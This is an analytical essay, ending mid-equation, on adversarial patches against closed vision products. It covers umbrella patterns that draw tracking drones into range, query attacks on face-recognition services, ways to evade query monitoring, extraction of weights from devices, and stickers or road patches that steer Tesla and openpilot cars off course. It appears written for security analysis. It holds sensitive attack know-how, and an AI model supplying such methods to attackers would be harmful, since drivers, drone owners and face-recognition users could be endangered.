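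This works only for products that an attacker can buy and run in realistic conditions, which excludes an airport's face-recognition system. An update may also change a product's neural network between the test and the attack. Morgulis and colleagues would have preferred to screen their signs on the car's own system, but that system worked only while the car was moving. They could, however, record its output from the car's internal network, so an owner may get better feedback than the dashboard provides.

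An attacker who tests many patches can also mistake a lucky one for a reliable one. A patch that works on 30% of approaches has only a 2.7% chance of passing three tests in a row, but among 20 such patches there is a 42% chance that at least one will pass all three. Retesting the apparent winner would usually expose this, with far less work than testing every patch many times.

### An umbrella that draws drones closer

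The clearest case of a weakly transferring patch defeating particular products involves consumer drones, many of which can automatically follow a chosen person at a set distance. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) printed adversarial patterns on umbrellas. The patterns make the drone's tracker draw too small a box around its target, so the drone responds as if the person had moved away and flies closer. The person can then catch it with a net gun or knock it down.

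The team computed patterns on four open trackers: three versions of SiamRPN and the newer MixFormer. In digital tests, they counted a frame as a success if the tracker's box was small enough, lay inside the umbrella and had high enough confidence. They then averaged the success rate over 81 combinations of size and confidence thresholds. "Progressive" patterns, which keep shrinking the box as the drone approaches, averaged 53.6% on the tracker they were computed on but only 4.0% on the others. Simpler patterns averaged 33.9% on their own tracker and 13.1% on the others. The simpler pattern that transferred best, computed on MixFormer, looks like a standing person and averaged 18.2% on the other trackers.

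These scores are not the share of flights in which a pattern worked, and they can look low even when a pattern works consistently. A pattern that shrank the box to 80% of the umbrella's area in every frame, with full confidence, would score 22%.

Xie and colleagues then tested their umbrellas on three drones, without access to the drones' software. The human-shaped pattern worked on all three, and the other umbrellas failed. The table shows how close each drone came to the human-shaped pattern in ten flights.

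| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | Already closer | Already closer | 80% |

A net gun has a range of nine metres, and the team caught a Mini 4 Pro with one. A known attack that shines light into a drone's cameras has a range of six metres. The team counted a crash when the drone came within half a metre of the person, who can hit it with the umbrella at that distance.

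These are system-level successes against closed products, and an attacker who had judged the pattern by its 18.2% might never have tried it. With only ten flights per drone, a result of 60% is compatible with a true rate from about 26% to 88%. Two of the drones are also made by DJI and may share tracking software, so they may not be independent targets. Still, luck is unlikely to explain why one umbrella defeated all three drones. These successes all came from one pattern, whereas those in the car tests were concentrated on one target.

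It is unclear how far the result extends to other drones. Bell quotes Xie in *UC Irvine Researchers Expose Critical Security Vulnerability in Autonomous Drones* as saying that the use of autonomous drones in public, or for security and police work, should be reconsidered. The team did not test any police drones. Some police drones carry zoom cameras that can follow a vehicle from 4.8 kilometres away, while the team designed its patterns for drones within about 20 metres.

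### How the control loop turns a small error into a long flight

A typical tracking drone doesn't measure its distance to the person directly. It remembers how large the person's box was when tracking began, and moves forwards or backwards to keep the box that size. An object of height *s* at distance *d* appears in the picture with height *fs*/*d*, where *f* is the camera's focal length. Suppose the drone starts at distance *d*₀ from a person of height *s_h*, and the tracker then locks onto a patch of umbrella of height *b*. The drone stops when the two apparent heights match:

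$$\frac{f\,b}{d} = \frac{f\,s_h}{d_0} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad d = d_0\,\frac{b}{s_h}$$

A drone that starts 12 metres away closes to 9 metres if *b* is three quarters of the person's height, and one that starts at 2 metres closes to half a metre if *b* is a quarter. Xie and colleagues write the same result as *d* = *λrd*₀, where *λ* is the umbrella's size relative to the person's and *r* is the box's size relative to the umbrella's. Their scoring defines *r* as a ratio of areas, but the derivation holds only if *r* is a ratio of lengths, so halving the distance takes a box with a quarter of the area.

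Unlike an error in a photograph, a wrong box in the drone's tracker makes the drone move for as long as the error lasts. The error tends to persist because the tracker searches for its target near the previous box, in an area scaled to that box's size. Once the box has shrunk onto the umbrella, the rest of the scene may lie outside the search area. The pattern also has to keep the tracker's confidence high, since the drone would not come closer if it lost its target.

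The Mini 4 Pro's remote control displays the tracking box, so the team can check the mechanism in a closed product. In one flight, the box shrank onto a small part of the pattern. The drone then flew forwards at 5 metres per second while descending at 2.5.

A single printed figure may not cause a crash from further away. Its height is fixed, so by the formula the drone should stop at a fixed fraction of its starting distance. To test this safely, the team built a drone and carried it by hand towards the umbrella until the box regained its original size, starting from seven points between 6 and 12 metres away. The simple MixFormer pattern brought the drone within 6 metres every time but never within half a metre. The progressive version, with smaller shapes nested inside larger ones, brought it within half a metre every time.

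The commercial drones did not always behave as the formula predicted. With the same umbrella and starting distance, the Mini 4 Pro came within 9 metres on some flights and not on others. Xie and colleagues suspect that the two lighter drones lack the Mini 4 Pro's tracking checks, and so chase the "shrunken" target at high speed. A product's control software can therefore make a patch more or less dangerous than its effect on the tracker would suggest.

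### A patch or a picture of a person?

The pattern on the umbrella that worked looks like a person, so the drones may simply have followed a small picture of a person. Xie and colleagues say it worked because attacks computed on transformers, the type of network MixFormer uses, tend to transfer better than those computed on older convolutional networks. Both explanations could be true.

An appendix to the extended paper describes two controls. None of the drones reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten tests, so covering the person was not enough. One of the SiamRPN patterns failed on the drones, although its range of colours was similar to the successful pattern's. These controls make it likely that the pattern itself mattered, as the team concludes. They do not show that it had to be adversarial, because the team reports no flight in which a commercial drone faced an umbrella with an ordinary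 picture of a person.

It did test such pictures digitally, by pasting a photograph of the tracked person onto the umbrella. On MixFormer, the photograph scored 46.3% and the human-shaped pattern 42.0%, even though the team had computed the pattern on that tracker. On the three SiamRPN trackers, the photograph averaged 32.5% and the pattern 18.2%. The team had tuned the size of the printed figure to get the best score, but an attacker could do the same.

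The photograph's average over all four trackers fell from 36.0% to 27.3% in a new place, and to 12.6% when the person was different too. The progressive patterns still scored 34.0% with both changed. This is evidence that optimisation makes a pattern more universal, but the team did not report this test for the human-shaped pattern, the only one that worked on the drones. The photograph's drop may also matter less than it seems, because the drone is following the person holding the umbrella, who can print their own photograph.

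Someone could easily run the missing control by printing an ordinary photograph and a plain silhouette on umbrellas, at the same size as the human-shaped figure, and flying each drone against all three umbrellas. If the photograph worked as well as the figure, the drones would still be vulnerable, but the attack would need no surrogate model and its success would be little evidence of how well adversarial patterns transfer.

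## What does query access add?

Xie and colleagues finished their umbrellas before flying the drones, so the flights could only show which umbrella worked. An attacker with query access can also use the target's outputs to improve the patch itself. The third premise of the argument for low risk, that attackers of closed products have no better method than transfer, is therefore false for cloud services that answer thousands of queries an hour. It is much closer to true for cars, where each query requires driving past a sign.

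### Replacing gradients with answers

An attacker who has the weights can calculate how each pixel of a patch affects the target's score. Without them, the attacker can estimate this by making small random changes to the patch and recording what happens to the score. If *b* random patterns *δ_i* each change the score by *Δ_i*, then

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\Delta_i\,\delta_i$$

is a rough estimate of the gradient. The attacker moves the patch a little in the direction *ĝ*, then repeats the process with new random patterns.

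The estimate is poor when there are many pixels, because a few random patterns cover only a few directions. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) calculated in *QEBA* that with 100 queries on a small colour picture (about 150,000 pixel values), the expected cosine similarity between the estimated and true directions is about 0.02, where 1 is perfect and 0 is useless. By their formula, limiting the search to a sixteenth of the dimensions doubles the similarity if those dimensions contain half of the gradient's length.

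Most query attacks therefore search a smaller space. *BadPart* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2024) alters one small square of the patch at a time. *Patch of Invisibility* (Lapid, Mizrahi and Sipper, 2023) adjusts about 120 numbers that control an image generator, instead of nearly 200,000 pixel values. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* combines pixel changes with a search for the best position, and enlarges the patch only when progress stalls.

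These methods need scores, but an attack is also possible when the target returns only a label. The attacker can paste each candidate patch onto many pictures and count how many the target mislabels. *Hard-label Black-box Universal Adversarial Patch Attack* (Tao, An and colleagues, 2023) does this with about 100 pictures. The count works much like a score, but it can't guide the search until a patch fools the target on at least one picture.

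Yes-or-no answers are most useful when the target's answer is close to changing, because tiny random changes to the picture then flip it. Li and colleagues therefore start from a picture that already gets the wrong answer and gradually make it resemble the picture they want. The patch attack in *Query-Efficient Decision-based Black-Box Patch Attack* (2023) similarly starts with material from the class the attacker wants the target to report, such as part of a picture of an elephant.

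An attacker can also train a substitute model on the target's outputs and compute a white-box patch on it, as Na and colleagues did with their shadow model in the reconstructed shop. The attacker needs only the output labels and can submit ordinary photographs, which should make the queries harder to recognise as an attack. The patch still has to transfer from the substitute to the target, and Lapid and colleagues object that a good substitute requires knowledge of the target's architecture and training data.

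### Using queries to tune a transfer attack

Attackers can save a great many queries by taking gradients from surrogates and using the target's answers only for tuning. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Simultaneously Optimizing Perturbations and Positions for Black-box Adversarial Patch Attacks*, did this for face recognition. They computed patches on several open models by maximising a weighted sum,

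$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i\,\ell_i, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{n}\rho_i = 1$$

Here *ρ_i* is the weight of surrogate *i*, and *ℓ_i* measures how well the patch fools it. For dodging, *ℓ_i* is one minus the surrogate's confidence in the person's true identity, and for impersonation it is the confidence in the chosen identity. A small network outputs the weights, the patch's position on the face and the step size of the optimisation. The attacker uses these settings to optimise the patch's pixels against the surrogates, then queries the target with the resulting patch and updates the network according to the target's score.

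The team tested four open models and Tencent's commercial face-recognition service. Each attack on an open model used the other three as surrogates, and the attack on Tencent used all four. The table gives success rates, with the average number of queries in brackets. "Transfer alone" is GenAP, an earlier patch method that makes no queries.

| Target | Dodging, transfer alone | Dodging, with queries | Impersonation, transfer alone | Impersonation, with queries |
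|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 58.5% | 96.7% (11) | 28.8% | 72.8% (27) |
| ArcFace34 | Not reported | 72.9% (18) | Not reported | 50.3% (66) |
| ArcFace50 | 57.0% | 72.1% (27) | 27.5% | 49.5% (36) |
| CosFace50 | 56.5% | 62.5% (23) | 24.3% | 40.1% (77) |
| Tencent | Not reported | 52.2% (46) | Not reported | 37.6% (91) |

The gains over transfer alone range from 6 to 44 percentage points. Queries account for only part of these gains, because GenAP also computes its patterns differently and keeps the patch in a fixed place. The missing baseline matters most for Tencent, where nobody can tell how many of the successes needed queries.

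Much of the attacks' success clearly came from the surrogates. An attack that estimated gradients from queries alone needed about 2,000 queries or more per face. It succeeded in 66% of dodging attempts on FaceNet but only 42% to 43% on ArcFace50 and CosFace50, which is worse than GenAP did without any queries. Starting gradient estimation from the tuned patch worked best. On FaceNet, this raised the impersonation success rate from 73% to 87% but took about 1,300 queries instead of 27.

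The bracketed query counts also seem to cover only successful attacks. The settings allow up to 250 queries per face. If every failed dodging attack on Tencent used all 250, the average over all faces would be about 144, not 46.

Wei and colleagues then printed patches that had worked digitally and had people wear them. Tencent's service misidentified people wearing dodging patches in 33% of video frames, and it identified people wearing impersonation patches as the chosen target in 25%. These rates are useful to an attacker who needs only one wrong frame. But the team made each patch for one photograph of one face, so none was universal.

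Attacks on whole images benefit similarly from combining surrogates with queries. *Transferability of White-box Perturbations* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports a success rate of about 90% on four commercial services, with an average of 200 queries.

### Why a universal patch needs more queries

A change that helps a patch in one scene may hurt it in another, so an attacker who wants a universal patch has to score each candidate on several scenes. If a search takes *R* steps, tries *b* candidates at each step and scores each candidate on *n* scenes, the number of queries is

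$$Q = R\,b\,n$$

An attack on a single picture has *n* = 1, while the universal attack in *Sparse-RS* (2020) uses batches of 30 pictures. If every picture counts as a query, a budget of 100,000 queries would cover about 3,300 candidate patches. The resulting patches made VGG, an open classifier, give a chosen wrong label to 71% of pictures.

Cheng and colleagues save queries by estimating the direction of each update on one randomly chosen picture and checking the updated patch on five others. Even so, universal patches were less effective than single-picture patches for the same number of queries. After 10,000 queries to Monodepth2, which estimates distance, a patch made for one picture caused an average error of 9.1 metres, and a universal patch 2.4 metres. On FlowNet2, which estimates motion between two frames, a single-picture patch caused an error of 7.5 pixels after 5,000 queries, while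 a universal patch needed about 200,000 queries to cause a similar error.

A few scenes can be enough if they closely resemble one another. In *Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems*, the software aligns every face before comparison, and the patch always sits on the forehead. The search builds a grey pattern from soft blobs. At each step, it tries a batch of random blobs and keeps the one that lowers the similarity score most. The published algorithm scores each blob on only two photographs of one person.

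A search using about 10,000 queries to ArcFace, an open model, produced a patch that defeated face matching for 81% of pairs in a standard collection. A plain grey rectangle succeeded in 2% and a strip of another person's forehead in 6%, so the search made a large difference. The same patch succeeded in 86% of cases on FaceNet without any queries to that model, but the forehead strip succeeded in 68%. When ten people wore the patch, ArcFace misidentified them in 63% to 72% of frames, depending on the lighting and the set of faces used for comparison. The experiments did not include a commercial service.

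Detectors must handle much more varied scenes. Lapid and colleagues searched for universal patches that hide people from five open detectors. The table gives average precision for people in digital tests, where a lower figure means a stronger attack. "Random search" changes pixels at random and keeps the changes that improve the attack. It achieved so little that it serves as a rough control for the effect of covering part of the body.

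| Detector | No patch | Random search | Best patch transferred from another detector | Query search on this detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-YOLOv3 | 100 | 80 | 31 | 23 |
| Tiny-YOLOv4 | 93 | 80 | 44 | 16 |
| YOLOv5s | 94 | 74 | 36 | 29 |
| SSD-L | 72 | 67 | 42 | 37 |
| L-DETR | 95 | 89 | 77 | 57 |

Querying the target helped on all five detectors, but on three of them the gain over the best transferred patch was under ten points. An attacker with four ready-made patches could have found the best one by briefly testing each. The gain was largest on Tiny-YOLOv4 and L-DETR, where transfer worked worst.

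The search also required more queries than the stated 110,000. That figure is 110 candidates times 1,000 rounds, but the published algorithm averages each candidate's score over a set of photographs. With 30 photographs per candidate, the attacker would have to submit 3.3 million pictures.

Two teams have shown that a universal search can succeed on a live commercial service without a surrogate. Tao and colleagues allowed 50,000 queries and used only the labels the services returned. Their patches produced the chosen wrong label in 74% of cases on average across Microsoft Azure and Clarifai. Cheng and colleagues attacked a Google service that estimates depth in portraits. After 50,000 queries, a patch covering 2% of the picture reduced the estimated depth of the area it covered by 43.5%, an error that would do little harm by itself.

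### How long the queries take

*Real-World Transferable Adversarial Attack on Face-Recognition Systems* lists the rate limits that face-recognition services set in 2025. Microsoft's Azure Face allowed 20 calls a minute on its free tier and 10 a second by default on paid tiers. Amazon Rekognition allowed 25 to 100 a second for face detection, depending on the region, and 5 a second for some operations on stored collections of faces. Commercial plans for Face++ started at roughly 3 a second, according to a consultancy's article that the study cites.

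| Search | Queries | At 20 a minute | At 3 a second | At 10 a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues, average successful dodging attack on Tencent | 46 | 2 minutes | 15 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Universal forehead patch | 10,000 | 8 hours | 56 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Tao and colleagues; Cheng and colleagues | 50,000 | 42 hours | 5 hours | 83 minutes |
| Lapid and colleagues, with 30 photographs per candidate | 3.3 million | 115 days | 13 days | 4 days |

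The study describes the limits as tight and says they make attacks that need many queries time-consuming. But an attacker making a universal patch needs to run the queries only once and can then use the patch on any number of scenes. A wait of 17 minutes or even 42 hours would deter few people who had a serious reason to attack. Cheng and colleagues found no rate limit on the Google service and finished their 50,000 queries in under four hours.

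The cost of queries is unlikely to stop an attacker either, though the study gives no prices. If a service charged $1 per thousand queries, the forehead patch would cost $10 and a search with 50,000 queries would cost $50. Only the search with 3.3 million queries would be a substantial expense, at $3,300.

### When the only answer is on a dashboard

To test a patch on a car's sign-recognition system, the car's owner has to print it, put it on a sign, drive past and watch the display, because they cannot upload a picture to the system. Wang and colleagues estimated that 30 runs with one patch would take at least ten hours, or 20 minutes each. At that rate, 10,000 queries would take 139 days of nonstop driving, not counting the time to print thousands of patches.

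Each drive also gives the attacker very little information. A score can reveal a slight improvement after one query, but a display shows only whether the car recognised the sign. If a change to the patch made it hide the sign on 35% of approaches instead of 30%, the attacker would need about 1,400 approaches with each version to detect the improvement reliably. If the car recognises the sign every time, as it did with most of the patches Wang and colleagues tried, the attacker learns nothing about how to improve the patch.

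A method that adjusts only a few settings would be more practical. The successful dodging attacks on Tencent took an average of 46 queries, and 46 drives would take about 15 hours. Wei and colleagues' method relies on scores, so someone would have to adapt it to yes-or-no answers, and it would then probably need more drives. In digital tests, it made NanoDet, a small open detector, misread traffic signs in 69% of cases after an average of 36 queries. No one appears to have published an attempt to run such a search on a car through its display. An attacker who gets into the car's computer can avoid the driving, as researchers did when they ran searches inside a Tesla.

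An attacker could automate queries to a purchased security camera by pointing it at a screen, playing videos of people with different patches, and having a program record the alerts. If each trial took 30 seconds, 10,000 trials would take about three and a half days with nobody present. Each trial would show only whether the camera raised an alert, and a patch that works on a screen might fail in print.

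### Can a service stop the search?

One obvious defence is to return less information, which can work against a particular method. Wang, Yao and colleagues, for example, designed their face-mask attack for models that return embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a face. They could not run it directly on commercial services that return only a confidence score, so they relied on transfer instead, which mostly worked badly.

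Hiding the confidence scores as well would block Lapid and colleagues' search but not the methods that use labels. Object detectors are also vulnerable without scores. *Out-of-the-box* (Navaratnarajah, Kelly and Chockler, 2025) uses only the position and label of each box, and reports attacks at least as good as those of other black-box methods. These attacks alter individual pictures and are not printed patches.

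Hiding scores slows an attack. Using only the system's decisions, Li and colleagues brought about 40% of their altered pictures within a strict limit on visible change after 5,000 queries, and at least 96% after 20,000. Companies may also be reluctant to hide scores from the developers who pay for them. Li and colleagues point out that users of the finished application, such as a phone's face login, usually see only whether they passed. An attacker may therefore get much more informative answers by signing up as a developer than by using the product they want to fool.

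A service can also look for suspicious queries. Cao and colleagues say query attacks easily raise alarms, but they offer no measurements. An attack on one picture leaves an obvious trace because the attacker submits thousands of nearly identical images. Blacklight, a leading defence, computes a short code (a hash) for each incoming picture and flags the picture if its code matches earlier ones.

A universal search can use a different photograph for each query, which removes much of this trace. *You Only Query Once* (2021) describes universal attacks on whole images, designed to use very few queries per picture. Cheng and colleagues added random noise to every picture as well, and Blacklight detected none of their queries in searches of up to 800,000 queries. Tao and colleagues report that a query-monitoring defence failed to stop their attack.

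These are good examples of attackers adapting, but the attackers ran the tests. Cheng and colleagues set up Blacklight in front of open models, and nobody was trying to improve the defence in response. A company can also use information that such tests leave out, including payment details and account history. An employee who looked through the uploads would probably notice tens of thousands of pictures with the same garish square. Monitoring may therefore catch careless attackers, though an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts.

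None of this protects a camera or car that processes images on board, because the manufacturer may never learn of the owner's tests.

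## What would stolen weights add?

An attacker who had a product's weights would need neither surrogates nor thousands of queries. They could compute a patch directly on the target network, which usually works much better, as it did in the reconstructed shop. To do this to a product on sale, the attacker has to extract the weights and then use them to make a printed patch that fools the whole product. Researchers have made progress on both steps, but mostly in separate projects.

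### Getting weights out of a device

A cloud service keeps its weights on the company's servers, so stealing them takes a break-in or an insider. Phones, cameras, drones and cars often run their networks on board, so every customer has a copy of the weights, even if the device restricts access to it.

Phone apps are often the easiest target. An app that recognises images offline has to contain its model, and anyone can unpack the app and copy the model unless the developer has encrypted it. Encryption makes copying harder but not impossible, because the app normally has to decrypt the weights in the phone's memory before using them.

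A chip can also leak weights while it works, because its electromagnetic emissions vary slightly with the numbers it processes. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (*BarraCUDA*, 2023) used these emissions to recover weights from two Nvidia Jetson computers, which are small boards for running neural networks inside other devices. The network was a version of EfficientNet, an open image classifier. Recording the emissions took ten days on the older board and one day on the newer one. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, reports about 15 million recordings from the older board. After another day or two of processing, the team could recover one weight every five or six minutes.

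At five minutes per weight, recovering a network with five million weights would take one computer about 48 years, or 1,000 computers about 17 days if the work divided perfectly. Horvath and colleagues note that much of the work can run in parallel, and consider moderate-size models "well within the capabilities of well-resourced adversaries". Their attacker also has to open the device and know the network's architecture.

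More recent work has extended the method to harder targets, but on a small scale. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) reports the first extraction of weights from Tensor Cores, the units that do most of the arithmetic for neural networks on newer Nvidia chips. The test network had only two layers, far fewer than a commercial detector. The paper adds that a thief may need only a small share of the weights if the product is a lightly modified public model. *Guess My Weight* (2026) is about recovering a single 32-bit weight from measurements of power use.

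Breaking a device's security can be much faster than inferring weights one by one. In 2023, three doctoral students at TU Berlin gained full control of Tesla's Autopilot computer by briefly disturbing the power supply to its chip. The test equipment maker Keysight (2024) identifies the computer as Hardware 3, and Aussiedlerbote's *Berlin hackers take Tesla's autopilot apart* reports that it came from a scrapped car. The Chaos Computer Club's announcement of their talk, *Back in the Driver's Seat*, reports that the attack let them extract arbitrary code, user data and cryptographic keys, but it does not mention weights.

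Members of the team later repeated the attack on Hardware 4, which Tesla introduced in 2023. *Glitching AP4* (Kühnapfel, Werling and colleagues) reports 292 successes in 60,083 attempts on one chip. The equipment made about 33 attempts a second, so a success took about six seconds on average. The main barrier to such attacks is expertise rather than equipment, which starts at tens of dollars according to *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026).

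On Hardware 4, Tesla encrypts the weights and decrypts them only inside protected memory. Kühnapfel and colleagues say an attacker can extract the key that encrypts the weights, and that outsiders could then study weaknesses such as vulnerability to adversarial attacks. They do not report decrypting any weights or rebuilding the network. On the newer computer, they found no new protection against their attack, but they expect outside analysis to become harder.

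### Full control of a Tesla, but no gradients

Even an attacker who controls the computer may be unable to calculate gradients. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes work on a Model S with an earlier Autopilot computer, whose firmware was not encrypted. The team had root access (full control of the operating system) and found a file describing the structure of the network that detects rain. But Tesla had converted the network's arithmetic to 8-bit integers and compiled some layers from private code, so the team treated the whole network as a black box, feeding it pictures and reading its output.

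Each trial took at least a second. The team tried standard black-box methods, including estimating gradients and training a substitute model, but found them too slow or too weak. It settled on particle swarm optimisation, starting with 50 random noise patterns. In each round, the method moves every pattern towards a mixture of its own best version so far and the best version of any pattern so far.

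The rain network scores each picture between 0 and 1, and the wipers start when the score passes a threshold (the team's example is 0.25). Noise that people could hardly see raised one picture's score from 0.0113 to 0.8204. When the team fed the altered picture to the computer, the wipers started moving fast.

The team could not reproduce this noise outside the car. Confining it to a patch lowered the score, though not below the threshold, and the patch was still too hard to recreate physically. The team therefore began a new search with a television in front of the car, so that every candidate image passed through the real camera. Random black and white dots had little effect, perhaps because the camera could not resolve them. A computer-generated texture resembling water or stone had the same effect as sprinkling water on the windscreen.

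At a second per trial, ten thousand trials would take under three hours, compared with months of driving past a sign. Root access was therefore valuable mainly as a fast form of query access. The attacker needs it only on their own car, since the victim's car just has to see the result.

### Hidden lanes and false lanes

The team also attacked lane recognition, which Autopilot uses to steer. It placed patches around the left lane line, and the line disappeared from the car's display. But the team thought a driver would notice even the smallest arrangement that worked. It concluded that it would be difficult to hide a lane from a moving Tesla using unobtrusive markings, and suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly covered lines.

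Creating a false lane was much easier. Adding three tiny squares to a camera picture made the network report a lane with high confidence. The team then put small stickers on the ground at an intersection, and the car, steering itself, followed them towards the lane for oncoming traffic. In tests of sign recognition, appearing attacks also succeeded far more often than hiding attacks.

In replies quoted in Electrek's *Hackers show how Tesla Autopilot can be tricked*, Tesla said that drivers would not face a television directly in front of the windscreen, which is fair. It also dismissed the lane attack as "not a real-world concern", because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to do so. That defence depends on the driver noticing the error in time, and in making it Tesla did not dispute that the stickers misled the car.

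In 2021, Jing, Tang and colleagues, in *Too Good to Be Safe*, studied the false-lane attack more systematically on the same model of car, with the same software version. They also searched inside the Autopilot computer without gradients. Instead of adjusting thousands of pixels, they described each marking by its length, width, position, brightness, angle and the number of pieces. They then looked for the marking *x* with the highest score

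$$S(x)=\frac{V_{\text{lane}}(x)}{V_{\text{perturb}}(x)}$$

*V*_lane is the network's total confidence over the false lane's pixels, and *V*_perturb is the total brightness the marking adds to the picture. A high score therefore means that a faint marking makes the network detect a false lane with high confidence. Because most of these settings are physical measurements, the team could recreate the best marking on the road without printing a complicated pattern.

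In five test pictures, the best markings were 1 to 5 centimetres wide and roughly 60 to 130 centimetres long. On the road, the team used white stickers one centimetre wide, either a single strip 1.5 metres long or two shorter ones. The car detected a false lane at distances between 3 and 15 metres, in both bright and dark conditions. In a test at a crossroads, the car, steering itself at about 40 km/h, followed the false lane 5.1 metres sideways into the path of oncoming traffic.

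This is a system-level success on a production car, but the paper does not give the number of attempts. The stickers also worked where the real lane lines disappeared, so the network had little correct input to counter them. They are closer to a very thin lane line than to a universal adversarial patch. The search found where to put them and how small they could be, but someone might find a cruder version by hand.

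A driver would have more time to react than Jing and colleagues estimate. They argue that the driver could not react in time because the car would move 5.1 metres sideways in 0.918 seconds. At 40 km/h, the car would have to head 30 degrees off course from the first moment to do that, but a real car turns gradually. Tesla confirmed that the attack could change the car's behaviour, repeated that drivers must pay full attention, and mentioned no plan to fix the weakness.

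### Openpilot, a product with public weights

Openpilot is a driver-assistance system from comma.ai that owners add to ordinary cars using a dashcam-like device. Anyone can download its driving model, so attacks on it show what an attacker can do with full access. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) designed patches that look like dirty road repairs and make openpilot steer out of its lane.

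Fooling a single frame achieves almost nothing here. The software could change the steering angle by at most 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. Even if one frame led it to request a 90-degree turn, the steering would change by only 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrived, moving a car at 45 mph sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The patch has to keep working while the car's own movement changes the camera's view. In symbols,

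$$I_t = C(z_t,p), \qquad z_{t+1}=M\big(z_t,\,u(I_t)\big)$$

Here *z_t* is the car's position and direction at frame *t*, and *C* gives the camera's picture *I_t* of the road with patch *p*. The function *u* is the steering openpilot chooses, and *M* is a model of how the car moves. Sato and colleagues simulated this loop while optimising the patch. They could not calculate gradients through the steering software, so their objective was to bend the lane lines the network detected.

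They tested the method on 40 recorded clips of real drives, adding the patches digitally. Each clip was used for two attacks, one to the left and one to the right. An attack succeeded if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, which the team took as a driver's average reaction time. At the three levels of visibility tested, 97.5% to 100% of attacks succeeded, taking about 0.9 seconds on average.

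The team also compared its patches with two simpler attacks. One used expectation over transformation on a single frame, a standard white-box approach that ignores the car's movement. The other drew straight white lines across the patch area, trying every combination of end points and keeping the best. The table gives success rates for different patch lengths.

| Patch length | Patch optimised with the car's movement | Patch optimised on a single frame | Best white lines |
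|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66% | 0% | 3% |
| 18 m | 83% | 9% | 14% |
| 24 m | 91% | 21% | 31% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 54% |

Even though the attacker had the weights, the single-frame patches did slightly worse than plain lines at every length. Gradients helped a great deal only after the team also modelled how the car would respond. Someone who stole the network but not the control software around it might therefore gain much less than these headline results suggest.

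The patches were also enormous. The largest tested was 5.4 metres wide and 36 metres long, or about 194 square metres. Dividing the attack into eight smaller pieces still gave a 94% success rate, and the team estimates that two people could lay each piece in 5 to 10 seconds. But the team computed each patch for one stretch of road and one direction, so they were not universal.

### What happened on a real car

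Sato and colleagues tested the later stages of the attack in three separate ways. One was a driving simulator, where they used a single 70-metre patch for each scenario. The patch made the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in all ten runs from each of 18 starting positions.

To test a printed patch, the team built a paper road at one-twelfth scale and filmed it with openpilot's own camera. The software's turn command was 24.5 degrees to the left with the patch, close to the intended 23.4 degrees, and 0.9 degrees to the right without it. The effect persisted across 12 lighting conditions and 45 viewing positions. This is good evidence that the patch can still work after being printed and filmed, although the camera was not on a moving car.

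For the test on a real car, the researchers installed openpilot in a 2019 Toyota Camry and placed cardboard boxes beside the lane. They fed false lane lines, recorded in the simulator, directly into the software instead of putting a patch on the road. The car hit the boxes at about 28 mph in all ten runs with the false lines, and in none of the ten runs without them. The Camry's automatic emergency braking never activated. Its collision warning sounded in five runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact.

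The Camry test shows that false lane lines can cause a collision despite the car's other safety features, but not that a full-size print on a road would produce those lines. Sato and colleagues acknowledge this gap, explaining that they had no private test track and that openpilot would not engage on their car below 28 mph.

It is also unclear whether drivers would intervene. The team showed 100 people pictures of the approaching patch and asked when they would take over the steering. Fewer than 25% chose a point before the patch took effect, even with the most visible version. But the survey excluded people who would have taken over on the ordinary road, and answering questions about still pictures is very different from sitting in a moving car.

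### What a thief would still have to solve

Nobody appears to have published a case of extracting the weights of a closed vision product, using their gradients to compute a patch, and then fooling the same product with a printed copy. The teams that misled a Tesla on the road worked without gradients, while the openpilot team had gradients but did not test a full-size print. Stolen weights are therefore a plausible but undemonstrated way to overcome weak transfer.

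With stolen weights, an attacker could compute how the network responds to a given picture, but still couldn't know exactly which picture the camera will produce. Printing and filming would still weaken the patch, as they did in the reconstructed shop. The attacker would also have to allow for distance, angle and light, and for whatever the product does with the network's output, such as keeping signs in memory.

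However, someone who has extracted weights from a device usually owns that device and can test each printed patch on it. Having both the weights and the device is much more useful than having either alone. The attacker can use the weights to design good candidates and then test them on the device to find failures caused by the camera or the control software, needing perhaps a few dozen trials instead of thousands.

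Updates limit how long stolen weights stay useful. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer downloads its weights from the company, so Tesla can replace them without recalling the car. Sato and colleagues tested patches on three versions of openpilot's lane model that had very different architectures. Patches succeeded at least 90% of the time on the version they were made for, but only 63% of the time on average when transferred to another version. A smaller update would probably reduce a patch's success rate less, and an attacker who still had access to the device could extract the new weights and make a new patch.

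## Do shared backbones close the gap?

Training a vision network from scratch takes a lot of data and computing, so many developers adapt a public pretrained network instead. An attacker may therefore already have part of a closed product's network, and the product may differ from open models much less than the second premise of the argument for low risk assumes. How much this helps an attacker depends on how much of the public network remains in the product.

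### How a patch could carry over

Call a product's backbone *f* and its head *h*. For a picture *x*, the features are *f*(*x*), a long list of numbers, and the answer is *h*(*f*(*x*)). The attacker has *f* but not *h*. They can still look for a patch that disturbs the features as much as possible over many scenes:

$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\Big[\big\lVert f(A(p,x,l,t)) - f(x)\big\rVert\Big]$$

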